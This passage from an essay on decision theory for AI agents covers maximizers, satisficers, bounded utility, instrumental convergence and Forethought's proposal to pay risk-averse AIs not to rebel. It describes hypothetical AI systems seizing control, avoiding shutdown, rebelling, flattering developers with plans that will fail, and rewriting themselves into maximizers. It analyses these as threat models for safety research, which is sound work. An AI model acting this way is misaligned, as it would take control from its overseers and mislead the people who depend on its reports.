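The second premise is plausible for small, safe actions such as another count or a better lock, but less plausible for ambitious ones, because they can backfire. Suppose the bin will be full in the morning with probability 0.9999 if the agent leaves it alone. The agent could also take control of the whole building, which would make the bin perfectly safe if it worked. But there is a 0.001 probability that people would discover the attempt, switch the agent off and empty the bin. Taking control would therefore leave the bin full with probability 0.999, so the agent doesn't try it. No plan can improve on 0.9999 by more than 0.0001, so the agent chooses an ambitious plan only if it is more reliable than leaving the bin alone.

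This restraint weakens if greater capability makes the agent better at carrying out ambitious plans. But it may also make the agent better at counting and locking, which raises the probability of success that an ambitious plan has to exceed. The argument from doubt therefore shows that a maximizer prefers the surest plan, which need not be the largest, but it doesn't establish that a more capable agent will be more dangerous.

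The premises also narrow an exception that some writers make for satiable goals. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* observes that for many utility functions, maximization quickly leads to an interest in controlling everything. A footnote exempts agents that are easily satiable or care only about the near future. If all three premises hold, an easily satiable agent qualifies for this exemption only if it also runs out of ways to make success more likely.

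### Thorstad's objection: agents with more than one value

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as money, power or staying switched on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate when discussing it. The weakest is that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those means. Arguments for catastrophe need the strongest claim, that agents would pursue those means to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish this last claim.

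The gap between the claims arises because agents usually have several values. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. For the bin agent, this is an objection to the first and third premises together. If its utility also depends on how its actions affect people, then effort that harms people has a downside for the agent.

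A ceiling on utility does restrain a maximizer when its objective includes something that can outweigh the little that remains to be gained. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 from a full bin in the morning and loses 0.01 by locking its colleagues out for the night. If locking the door raises the probability of a full bin from 0.98 to 0.9999, the agent gains 0.0199 and locks it. If the probability is already 0.995, the gain is only 0.0049, and the agent leaves the door open. When the probability of success is p, further precautions can add at most 1 − p, so a modest concern for other people is enough to restrain the agent once success is likely. An agent that gets a utility of 1 from every additional paperclip has no such limit, because enough paperclips outweigh any fixed penalty.

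Whether advanced systems will have such concerns, and whether they will be strong enough, depends on training. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He considers an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the objection, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do as an agent pursuing a goal over many steps, since the model didn't have to give up any progress towards a goal when it answered the question. In support of his optimism, Thorstad also notes that no known case of a trained system pursuing the wrong goal comes close to the degree of error that the catastrophic claim requires, and that many of the cases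 involve very simple systems.

He also criticizes a formal argument for instrumental convergence. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied the effect of shuffling rewards among the possible states of a simple environment. They found that at least as many of the shuffled versions favour moving to states with more options as favour moving to states with fewer. Since an agent that is shut down has no further options, this suggests that agents will tend to avoid shutdown.

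Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that replaces the single shutdown state. An agent can move around in it but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there, and developers could make them harmless by telling them about it. If, as someone might object, a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then the number of options is also a poor guide to how the agent will treat ordinary shutdown. Thorstad adds that shuffled rewards tell us little about a particular agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't luck that he lacks the reverse preference.

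These criticisms of the theorem don't affect the argument from doubt, which derives what a maximizer would do with one given utility function and doesn't depend on counting possible functions. If an agent cares only about its bin, it still has a reason to take every precaution that makes success more likely. This conditional conclusion is an instance of Thorstad's weakest claim, and it supports the stronger ones only for agents in which no other value outweighs the remaining gain.

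### Bales's objection: agents that do not maximize

Bales questions the third premise. He finds no exploitation argument for continuity, and he doubts that developers would also make AI systems immune to exploitation through trades by making them competent. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Presumably such cycles do little harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

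Immunity also protects an agent less than one might expect, because fraudsters usually rely on false information and employers on economic power, not on cycles in someone's preferences. Becoming immune takes effort that could go into other abilities, and exact maximization is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. Bales concludes that competition and training will at most push AI systems towards behaving more like maximizers, especially in situations they meet often or that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

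His other objection is that any behaviour can be described as maximizing expected utility. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. She ends up with an apple again and three pence less, but she has still maximized utility throughout if her utilities depend on the time, so that a banana is best at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Similarly, a bin agent that counts once and goes idle maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly that. The argument from doubt therefore needs the restriction in its third premise, that utility depends only on whether the task succeeds. A designer can write down a utility function that meets this restriction, but still has to find out whether training produces an agent that follows it.

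Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much stronger push towards maximization. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page on their book's website, they predict that training an AI system not to work too hard on a problem would produce a superficial fix that fails at superintelligence. They argue that planning that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little and takes care not to overdo it. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but the page reports no experiment that tests it. If they are right, the third premise holds for the most capable systems, where it matters most.

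Part of the argument from doubt still applies if Bales is right and real systems only approximate maximizers. Suppose an agent can estimate probabilities of success only to within one in a thousand. It can still tell that a guarded vault, with a 0.9999 chance of a full bin, is better than a locked cupboard, with a 0.98 chance, so it builds the vault. But it can't tell a 0.9999 chance from a 0.99999 chance, so whether it builds a second vault depends on errors in its estimates.

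## What concavity and a ceiling change: which gambles an agent accepts

Suppose the bin agent can have 80 paperclips for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of none. Both options average 80 paperclips. If a full bin has a utility of 10 and an empty one has a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 8. With those two utilities fixed, the agent's choice depends on the curvature of u. It gambles if 80 paperclips have their original utility of 6, but takes the certain 80 if they have a utility of 9.

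### Why strict concavity is risk aversion

An agent is risk-averse in a quantity if it always prefers the average of a gamble, for certain, to the gamble itself. Jensen's inequality connects this to concavity. For a concave u and an uncertain amount X,

E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X])

If u is strictly concave and X can take more than one value, the left side is strictly smaller.

To prove this, let m be the average of X. Because u is concave, some straight line touches its graph at m and never runs below it, so u(x) ≤ u(m) + k(x − m) for every x, where k is the line's slope. Averaging both sides over the possible values of X removes the term with k, because the average of X − m is zero, and leaves E[u(X)] ≤ u(m). The converse also holds, because Jensen's inequality for gambles with two outcomes is the definition of concavity. An agent that is averse to every gamble must therefore have a strictly concave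 u.

Suppose an agent's utility is u = √x, where x is the number of paperclips in a bin, and a fair coin flip will leave either 100 paperclips in the bin or none. The gamble averages 50 paperclips. Its expected utility is half of √100, or 5, which is also the utility of 25 paperclips, so the agent would swap the gamble for any certain amount above 25. Economists call 25 the certainty equivalent of the gamble. The risk premium is the average minus the certainty equivalent, or 50 − 25 = 25 paperclips.

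This agent is cautious about paperclips but not about utility. Like every expected-utility maximizer, it is indifferent between a utility of 5 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10.

If u is concave but has straight stretches, the agent is averse to only some gambles. If u = min(x, 100), an even chance of 20 or 60 paperclips is as good as 40 for certain, but an even chance of 50 or 150 is worse than 100 for certain. A ceiling without concavity can make an agent reckless. If u is 1 for at least 100 paperclips and 0 for fewer, an agent with 99 paperclips will stake them all on a one-in-a-million chance of 100.

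The usual measure of risk aversion is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x)

Here u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives of u. Because of the division by u′, multiplying u by a positive constant doesn't change A. For a small gamble, the risk premium is roughly half of A times the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If A is 0.01 per dollar, an agent facing a coin flip to win or lose $10 (a variance of 100) would pay about 50 cents to avoid it.

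For u = w, where w is wealth in dollars, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion is 0. For ln(1 + w) it is 1/(1 + w), so the agent becomes less averse to risk as its wealth grows. For 1 − e^(−αw) it is α at every level of wealth, a property called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

The logarithmic agent accepts a fair coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100 once it has more than $300. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 refuses the bet however rich it is, because its existing wealth w multiplies all the differences between its utilities by the same positive factor, e^(−αw), which doesn't change its choice. A CARA agent that refuses each of several independent bets also refuses all of them together. Many other risk-averse agents would accept a long enough series of bets that they refuse singly, so considering the bets as a series might lead them to abandon their caution.

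### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Much of the interest in concave and bounded utility goes back to a game that Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, now called the St Petersburg game. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The casino pays $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 if it first comes up on the second, $8 on the third and so on. These are the doubling prizes described earlier, with dollars in place of utilities. The nth prize is $2^n and has probability 1/2^n, so the average payout is infinite. An agent with u = w would pay any fixed sum to play, but few people would pay even $50.

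In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. For an agent with no other money who gets a utility of ln(1 + w) from w dollars, the game is worth about as much as $4.28 for certain. But if the casino instead pays e^(2^n) − 1 dollars for the nth prize ($6.39, $53.60, $2,980, $8.9 million and so on), that prize has a utility of 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite again. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that for any utility function without a ceiling, prizes can grow fast enough to make the expected utility infinite.

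If utility has a ceiling of M, the nth prize can add at most M/2^n to expected utility, so the total stays finite however large the prizes are. An agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) would pay about $7 for the original game and about $49 for the enlarged one.

Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, raises the same problem without an infinite series. In a version for the bin agent, a stranger asks for its 100 paperclips and promises to bring a much larger number tomorrow. The agent thinks there is a 1 in 10^20 chance that the stranger will do so. With u = x, a promise of 10^23 paperclips has an expected utility of 1,000, so the agent hands over its 100. If the agent were more sceptical, the stranger could persuade it by promising more.

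Concavity makes the mugging harder but does not prevent it. With ln(1 + x), the stranger must promise a number of paperclips with about 200 billion billion digits, but can write a large enough number briefly as 10^(10^21). With 1 − e^(−0.01x), no number is large enough, because the full bin has a utility of 0.63 and a 1 in 10^20 chance of any prize adds at most 10^−20. In general, if having nothing has a utility of 0 and the ceiling is M, a chance p of any prize is worth at most pM.

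A ceiling does not protect an agent against threats, however. Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 owns $10,000, and a stranger demands $5 to avert a 1 in 10^20 chance of the agent losing $4,400. The agent pays because it is so close to its ceiling that losing $5 barely lowers its utility, while each further dollar of loss lowers it more than the last. An agent with u = w would pay only a tiny fraction of a cent.

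### What a ceiling costs

The cap that protects an agent from the mugger also makes it refuse gambles that most people would want it to take. Suppose its utility from n people living good lives is 1 − 1/n², with 0 for nobody. Ten good lives for certain have a utility of 0.99, while a 90% chance of any number of good lives has an expected utility of at most 0.9. The agent would therefore choose ten good lives for certain over a 90% chance of ten billion. It would even choose four for certain, which have a utility of about 0.94, over that chance.

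A designer can change the scale at which this happens. Suppose the utility of n good lives is 1 − e^(−n/K), where K is 10 billion. This function is almost linear for numbers in the thousands or millions, so the agent sensibly prefers a 90% chance of 12 good lives to 10 for certain. It still refuses a mugger who demands five lives for a 1 in 10^20 chance of more. But it would choose 24 billion good lives for certain over a 90% chance of any larger number. Every utility function with a ceiling has such a point for any given chance below 100%, unless no certain option ever offers enough to get close to the ceiling.

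### Paying an AI system not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes putting this reluctance to use. The paper considers an AI system whose training gave it goals its developers did not intend. If the developers pay it a wage that it may spend on those goals, it has something to lose by rebelling. The size of the wage depends on the system's utility function, and the paper's main example is a CARA system with α = 0.01 per dollar. Such a system prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because it values that gamble at only about $38.

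In their central case, the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it some vast sum W, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will pay the promised x dollars and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.01W))

However large W is, the right side never exceeds 0.5. It is therefore enough that 1 − e^(−0.01x) exceeds 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98. Solving for x gives 100 × ln 51, or $393.18, which Forethought rounds up to $394. More generally, if the system puts the probability of payment at q and the probability of a successful rebellion at p, the necessary offer is

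x > (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p))

as long as q is greater than p.

Other utility functions give very different results. In the table below, the rebellion has a 50% chance of winning $10^30, and the two columns differ in how much the system trusts the developers to pay.

| Utility function | Offer needed at a 51% chance of payment | Offer needed at a 99% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|
| w | $9.8 × 10^29 | $5.1 × 10^29 |
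| ln(1 + w) | $2.6 × 10^29 | $1.4 × 10^15 |
| w/(w + 100) | $5,000 | $102 |
| 1 − e^(−0.000001w) | $3.9 million | $703,000 |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | $393 | $70 |

The logarithmic system is strictly risk-averse, but at a 51% chance of payment it still requires an offer of about a quarter of the prize. It accepts an offer x over a prize W when 0.51 × ln(1 + x) > 0.5 × ln(1 + W), so x must be about W to the power 50/51. Greater trust reduces the required offer to about the square root of the prize, but that is still $1.4 × 10^15, more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year. A larger prize would require a larger offer. Forethought points out that, in general, if utility has no ceiling, some prize is always large enough to make the system rebel, however generous and credible the offer and however small the rebellion's chance of success.

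A small offer is therefore enough only if utility has a ceiling, which concavity alone does not guarantee, and the system can get close to that ceiling with little money. The offer has to raise utility above a fraction p/q of the ceiling, which is 98% in the central case. The function 1 − e^(−0.01w) reaches that level at $393, and w/(w + 100) reaches it at $5,000. A system with u = w in a finite universe also has a ceiling, but it needs 98% of the universe to reach 98% of that ceiling.

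A low α can still be workable. At α = 0.000001, the system is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it treats ordinary business decisions much as a risk-neutral agent would. It would need an offer of about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day if it discounts future pay at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill think a day of superintelligent work would be worth far more.

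A system could also be paid to do particular tasks. Suppose that solving some safety problem would lower a system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A system with u = w would need to be paid almost 2% of the universe to solve it, whereas the system with α = 0.01 would need about $2.

### When payment does not work

If a system thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed (probability p) than the developers are to pay (probability q), no offer will dissuade it. When q is 0.99 and p is 0.995, even an infinite payment has an expected utility of only 0.99. A large, reliable wage makes rebellion less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Secure pay worth $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so the system would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Forethought accepts this limit and puts its hope in earlier, weaker systems, which might suspect that an apparent opportunity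 to rebel is a test. Their paid work could help to align the stronger systems that come later.

A system can also be too risk-averse. In an example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, a system can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With a risk aversion of α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. At α = 1, $10 is already so close to the utility ceiling that stealing has an expected utility of 0.99 and cooperating only 0.51. Above an α of about 0.07, the system prefers to steal, and offering it more than $394 would not change that. The developers would have to make their promise to pay more believable or the theft more likely to fail.

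Losses create a further difficulty, because 1 − e^(−αw) has no lower bound when w can be negative. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a system that wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones. Its score p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. With utility 1 − e^(−0.01p), it would reject a gamble that was nearly certain to produce blue paperclips, however many, if the gamble also carried a 1 in 100 million chance of producing 2,000 red ones.

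Forethought argues that such a system need not seize power to rule out catastrophes, because it cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. Suppose there is an independent 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling halves this chance to 10%. If the system cooperates, there is a 10.2% chance that the catastrophe happens but its pay has bought 394 blue paperclips, and a 9.8% chance that it happens without them. The blue paperclips reduce the harm by a factor of e^(3.94), or about 51, so the 10.2% counts as about 0.198%. Cooperating therefore totals 9.998%, just below the 10% from rebelling.

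The margin is narrow because the example uses nearly the smallest possible payment. The argument also requires the payment to do some good in the situations where the catastrophe happens. Otherwise, the system has no reason to accept the higher risk.

### The debate over the proposal

In the LessWrong comments on Forethought's post about the proposal, Alex Mallen argues that this kind of risk aversion conflicts with good terminal motives, meaning good things an agent values for their own sake. A system would have to take some risks to gain resources if it wanted to solve the alignment problem or coordinate a slowdown in AI development, or if it ran a company with trillions of dollars. Mallen, who also wrote Redwood Research's proposal for satisfying cheap preferences, sees risk aversion as a possible fallback for systems with less than about an 80% chance of taking over.

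Thornley replies that the proposal covers only the system's own resources. Hedge fund traders are usually cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that lead them to take more risks with the fund's. He also regards risk aversion as a failsafe, and the main aim of training is still to give the system good motives. During training, developers could tell a system to pick the option that scores highest under the desired utility function. A system that follows instructions would then do well in training without becoming risk-averse itself.

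The comparison with traders works best when a system values its pay separately from its work. It is weaker when the system values something in the world that money can buy, and *Risk-Averse AIs* gives an example. If a system cares only about human welfare, and each dollar buys the same amount of welfare, then risk aversion about money implies risk aversion about welfare. Such a system might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly benefit humanity greatly, because following it would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximization, and recommend goals such as following instructions within rules. Mallen's objection holds here, because the proposal restricts which good motives a developer can aim for.

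Steven Byrnes, another commenter, doubts that payment helps with work that people can't check. In his example, developers ask a system for a plan to align a much more powerful successor. The system can rebel, flatter the developers with a plan that will fail, or give honest advice that they may not accept. If it receives $500 whenever they accept its plan, flattery is certain to earn the money. Caring about the money then pushes the system towards flattery and gives it no reason to prefer honesty to rebellion.

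Thornley agrees that this follows from Byrnes's payment scheme but proposes a different one. The system would receive its wage for any advice unless someone catches it misbehaving, and it would receive a bonus later if people survive and approve of its work. Honest advice then pays at least as much as flattery and has a chance of the bonus.

In a further reply, Thornley considers a case in which even honest advice leads to catastrophe 99% of the time, while rebelling leads to catastrophe half the time. The system would still prefer honesty if it had at least a 49.5% chance of "banking" its pay, for example by making paperclips before the catastrophe. Its chance of a catastrophe without having banked its pay would then be 99% × 50.5%, or about 50%. This answer works only if the system trusts that people will later recognize good work and reward it.

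Other commenters object that a cautious system would wait until it was sure to win. One argues that risk-neutral or risk-seeking systems might be preferable because they would attempt takeovers that were likely to fail, and a failed takeover would be far more convincing evidence of danger than a deal. Thornley replies in Forethought's thread that this means accepting some chance, perhaps above 1%, that an attempt succeeds. A risk-averse system could reveal its goals more safely. Anyone with access to it could give it money to donate to a charity and see whether it spent the money on something else. MacAskill replied similarly to a question about warning shots on Forethought's newsletter, saying that compelling evidence from a paid system would have much the same effect without the damage. The critic in the thread still thinks people would take a failed takeover more seriously, and fears that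 a very cautious system might not accept deals either.

Elliot Callender calls the resulting system "a maximizer in a trenchcoat", because it would direct its optimization at avoiding risk. For example, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 that owns $800 and has a 1% chance of losing all of it would pay up to $343 to remove that risk, although its expected loss is only $8. Another commenter concedes that the system is a maximizer but points out that rebellion is also a risk. Both are right, because a strongly risk-averse agent seeks the most reliable way of getting a modest amount, and its risk aversion keeps it from rebelling only while cooperation is more reliable than rebellion.

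The same applies to threats. One commenter asks what the system would do if a foreign adversary threatened to destroy it unless it secretly helped them. Thornley expects it to refuse, because its developers can watch it more closely and make more believable promises and threats than the adversary can. The message might also be a test. But the $5 mugging shows that a threat needs little credibility to work if nothing offsets it, so the system's safety depends on its developers remaining the most credible party it deals with.

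All this applies to a system that already has the right preferences. Dhoot and colleagues are among the first to test whether training can produce them.

### Concavity with several goods

If an agent cares about a single quantity, the curvature of u affects only its choices involving gambles. Forethought warns that a flattening curve doesn't imply that a rich agent will work less hard for its next dollar. If going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $1,000 to $1,001, this means only that the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. If the agent cares about several goods, curvature also affects its choices when outcomes are certain.

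Suppose the bin agent has ten hours and can make either 40 paperclips or 10 staples in each hour. If its utility is the number of paperclips plus the number of staples, it makes 400 paperclips and no staples. If its utility is √(paperclips) + √(staples), each extra paperclip adds less than the one before, and at some point more time on staples adds more utility than more time on paperclips. The agent does best by spending eight hours on paperclips and two on staples, because at that point the last bit of time spent on each adds the same utility.

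| Hours on paperclips | Hours on staples | Paperclips | Staples | Sum of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 320 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 200 | 50 | 21.2 |

The agent still spends more time on the good it can make faster, so balancing the goods does not mean giving them equal time. It also uses all ten hours, because concavity changes how it divides its effort but gives it no reason to stop early.

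The concavity has to apply to each good separately. With a utility of √(paperclips + staples), the agent goes back to making 400 paperclips, because the square root of a total is highest when the total is highest. A reader who sees "diminishing returns" in a specification should therefore check whether the designer curved each term before adding them or curved only the sum. For example, developers may train a language model on separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. If they just add the scores, a large gain in one can make up for a terrible result in the other. Applying a concave function to each score first gives low scores more weight.

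Giving each good its own concave term does not guarantee that the agent will spend time on every good. The square root has an infinitely steep slope at zero, so the first staple is always worth some time. The function 1 − e^(−0.01x) has a finite slope there. Suppose the agent uses this function for both goods, has five hours, and can make either 40 paperclips or one staple an hour. Even after making 200 paperclips, it would gain about five times as much utility from another hour of paperclips as from an hour spent on a first staple, so it makes no staples. If the designer leaves a good out of the utility function entirely, the agent will use up any amount of that good to make one more paperclip.

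## Satiation in the utility function and satisficing in the choice rule

Suppose nine paperclips in the bin are enough. A designer can put this limit in the utility function by setting u = min(x, 9), where x is the number of paperclips in the bin, and having the agent maximize E[min(x, 9)]. This agent is a satiated maximizer. Or the designer can keep u = x and put the limit in the choice rule, so that the agent accepts any option with E[x] ≥ 9. This agent is a satisficer. If every outcome is certain and the agents can get at least nine paperclips, both find the same options acceptable, but under uncertainty they can disagree completely.

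### Simon's tests for "good enough"

The idea of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted a model of choice for organisms with limited ability to calculate. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) proposed that people often sort outcomes into just two or three classes, such as satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and take the first satisfactory option they find. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as very satisfactory. Simon argued that this can make sense even for a rational seller who prefers $25,000 to $16,000, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

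The journal version of Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* includes an estimate of how much work satisficing saves in chess. From the middle of a game, there are about 10^24 legal sequences of eight moves by each player. In the two positions Simon tried, a player looking for a clearly good move had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

For uncertain outcomes, Simon's 1953 draft has several tests that use a pay-off threshold k:

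- every possible outcome of the option pays at least k
- the option's average pay-off is at least k
- the probability of a pay-off below k is no higher than some small limit.

AI researchers usually use "satisficer" to mean an agent that accepts any option whose average result is at least some threshold k. If k is 9 paperclips, an option with a 90% chance of ten paperclips and a 10% chance of none just passes, because its average is exactly 9. The same option fails if every outcome has to yield at least 9. If the agent instead limits the probability of getting fewer than 9, the option passes only when that limit is 10% or more.

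Simon's threshold also changes with experience. A person raises it when satisfactory options are easy to find, and lowers it or looks at more options when they are hard to find. This ensures that the search eventually succeeds, but it makes the threshold a poor safety limit, because an AI system that adjusted its threshold this way would demand more as it became better at finding options.

### A tiny chance of 10^101 paperclips

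A comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* contrasts a satisficer with a satiated maximizer using a gamble that has a 10^−100 chance of yielding 10^101 paperclips and otherwise yields none. The gamble averages ten paperclips, so it passes the satisficer's test. The satiated maximizer values the prize as if it were only nine paperclips, so the gamble is almost worthless to it.

| Option | E[x] | Satisficer with threshold 9 | E[min(x, 9)] |
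|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | accepts | 9 |
| 99% chance of 9, otherwise none | 8.91 | rejects | 8.91 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | accepts | 8.1 |
| 8 for certain | 8 | rejects | 8 |
| 10^−100 chance of 10^101, otherwise none | 10 | accepts | 9 × 10^−100 |

If nine paperclips for certain are available, the satisficer may take either those or the gamble. But if the only options are a 99% chance of nine paperclips and the gamble, only the gamble passes. The satisficer then has to take the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The satiated maximizer takes the 99% chance.

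The satisficer is better at leaving things alone because it can stop once it has a 90% chance of ten paperclips, whereas the satiated maximizer still gains from any increase in that chance.

A designer can combine satiation and satisficing by capping the utility function and setting a threshold on its expected value. An agent that accepts any option with E[min(x, 9)] ≥ 8.9 rejects the extreme gamble, and it can stop when it is 99% sure of nine paperclips.

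Another commenter proposed an agent whose utility equals the expected number of paperclips up to nine and stays at nine from there on. This agent maximizes min(E[x], 9). Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, but as written it isn't. The agent is indifferent between 9 and 100 paperclips for certain. If a utility function over numbers of paperclips described its preferences, 9 and 100 would have the same utility, and a 50% chance of 9 would be as good as a 50% chance of 100. But those gambles average 4.5 and 50 paperclips, so this agent prefers the second. Capping an average is different from averaging capped amounts. Because min(x, 9) is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

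E[min(x, 9)] ≤ min(E[x], 9)

so any option that gives the satiated maximizer its full 9 also passes the satisficer's test, but the reverse doesn't hold.

The same issue arises when an agent has several thresholds. Suppose it needs an average of at least 9 paperclips and an average of at least 9 staples. A reply in the thread suggests combining such requirements into a single, stricter one by taking the smaller of the two surpluses and requiring its average to be positive. A coin flip that gives either 20 paperclips or 20 staples averages 10 of each, so it meets both original requirements. But it fails the combined one, because one good is always 9 short and the smaller surplus therefore averages −9.

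### Armstrong's argument that satisficers become maximizers

Armstrong's argument starts from a comparison between two agents that have the same utility function u:

E[u, if an agent maximizes u] ≥ E[u, if an agent satisfices u]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Therefore, if a satisficer can reach its threshold, it can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer. Armstrong excludes cases in which others penalize an agent for being a maximizer.

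Suppose the bin agent needs a forty-step plan to make nine paperclips, but could instead change a line of its program from "accept if the average is at least 9" to "take the best". This change is an acceptable plan and a much simpler one. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers find very good criteria for ruling out such changes.

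The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer. The word "want" in Armstrong's title suggests something stronger, but a satisficer does not prefer a higher expected utility to one that already meets its threshold. Something else has to lead it to become a maximizer, such as a search that tries simple plans first.

One reader found a case in which the satisficer has no other acceptable option. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, takes part in a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, her prospects are

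as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

as a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second reaches her threshold, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the game begins. Armstrong added the example to his post.

The example works only for thresholds above 8.5 and up to 9. At 8.5 or less, Sally has no need to change. Above 9, she would refuse the first prize anyway, and no strategy would bring her average above 9. Even within that range, the result depends on how she chooses between two acceptable prizes. If she flipped a coin between the 9 and the 10, her average before the toss would be 8.75, which is too low for her threshold of 9 but enough for any threshold up to 8.75. If she always held out for the 10, her average would be 9 and she would have no need to change.

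Even if Sally takes the 9 whenever the host offers it, she needn't become a maximizer in general. Binding herself to refuse the first prize in this one game would be enough. The problem arises because she applies her threshold again after the toss, when 9 paperclips are enough, although before the toss the threshold required her to make up for the risk of getting only 8. Commenters pointed out that an agent that chooses a whole strategy at the start and sticks to it would refuse the first prize without rewriting itself. Such an agent acts like a maximizer in this game because only the best strategy meets the threshold. In a game where several strategies meet it, the agent can still choose one that isn't the best.

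### What the replies to Armstrong establish

Several readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to modify itself if it already meets its threshold. This is correct for an agent that can reach its threshold without modification. One commenter pointed out in reply that this condition can't always hold, because an agent whose threshold is met whatever it does never gets anything done. The risk of self-modification therefore arises while the agent is still looking for a way to reach its threshold.

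The satisficing rule applies only to expected utility at the time of choice, so it doesn't make an agent value staying satisfied. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 would accept either 20 paperclips for certain or a 90% chance of an enormous number, though one commenter expected it to prefer the 20 because they are sure to keep it satisfied. A designer might add a requirement that expected utility never fall below the threshold. But an agent's expected utility changes as it learns. Once the bin agent has reached its threshold, its next look at the bin may reveal a shortage, so the surest way to meet the requirement is to stop looking. A reply in the thread predicts that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off.

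Other readers correctly argued that the result depends on the definition of a satisficer. In the game show, an agent with u = min(x, 9) values 9 and 10 paperclips equally, so its average utility is 8.5 whichever prize it takes, and it gains nothing by rewriting itself as an agent that wants more paperclips. One commenter described an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would avoid becoming an ordinary maximizer, which would soon exceed 11. Armstrong agreed that "satisficer" has several formal definitions, and that his argument applies to the one with a threshold on expected utility.

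The rule's most important gap is that it doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. A maximizer can also face ties, but exact ties are rare among real plans, whereas many plans may pass a satisficer's test. Even without changing its own program, a satisficer could build a separate maximizer to do the job, or a self-replicating machine that makes paperclips without being a maximizer. Either could continue long after the outcome was good enough to pass the satisficer's test. Replying to one such suggestion, Armstrong said that coding a ban on creating or becoming a maximizer "or something similar" is very tricky.

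Whether a satisficer is safe therefore depends largely on its tie-break. If it goes through a list of plans that starts with the most ordinary, it will probably leave the bin on the desk or lock it in a cupboard. If it has the same threshold but draws at random from a thousand acceptable plans, of which 990 are elaborate, it has a 99% chance of doing something elaborate.

### Turner's result on satisficers and power

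In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend Alexander Turner's 2021 theorem on shuffled rewards, which Thorstad criticizes, to satisficers. They define a satisficer as an agent that picks uniformly at random from the options whose expected utility is at least t. They show that, in a particular sense, such agents tend to keep their options open even if they never rewrite themselves.

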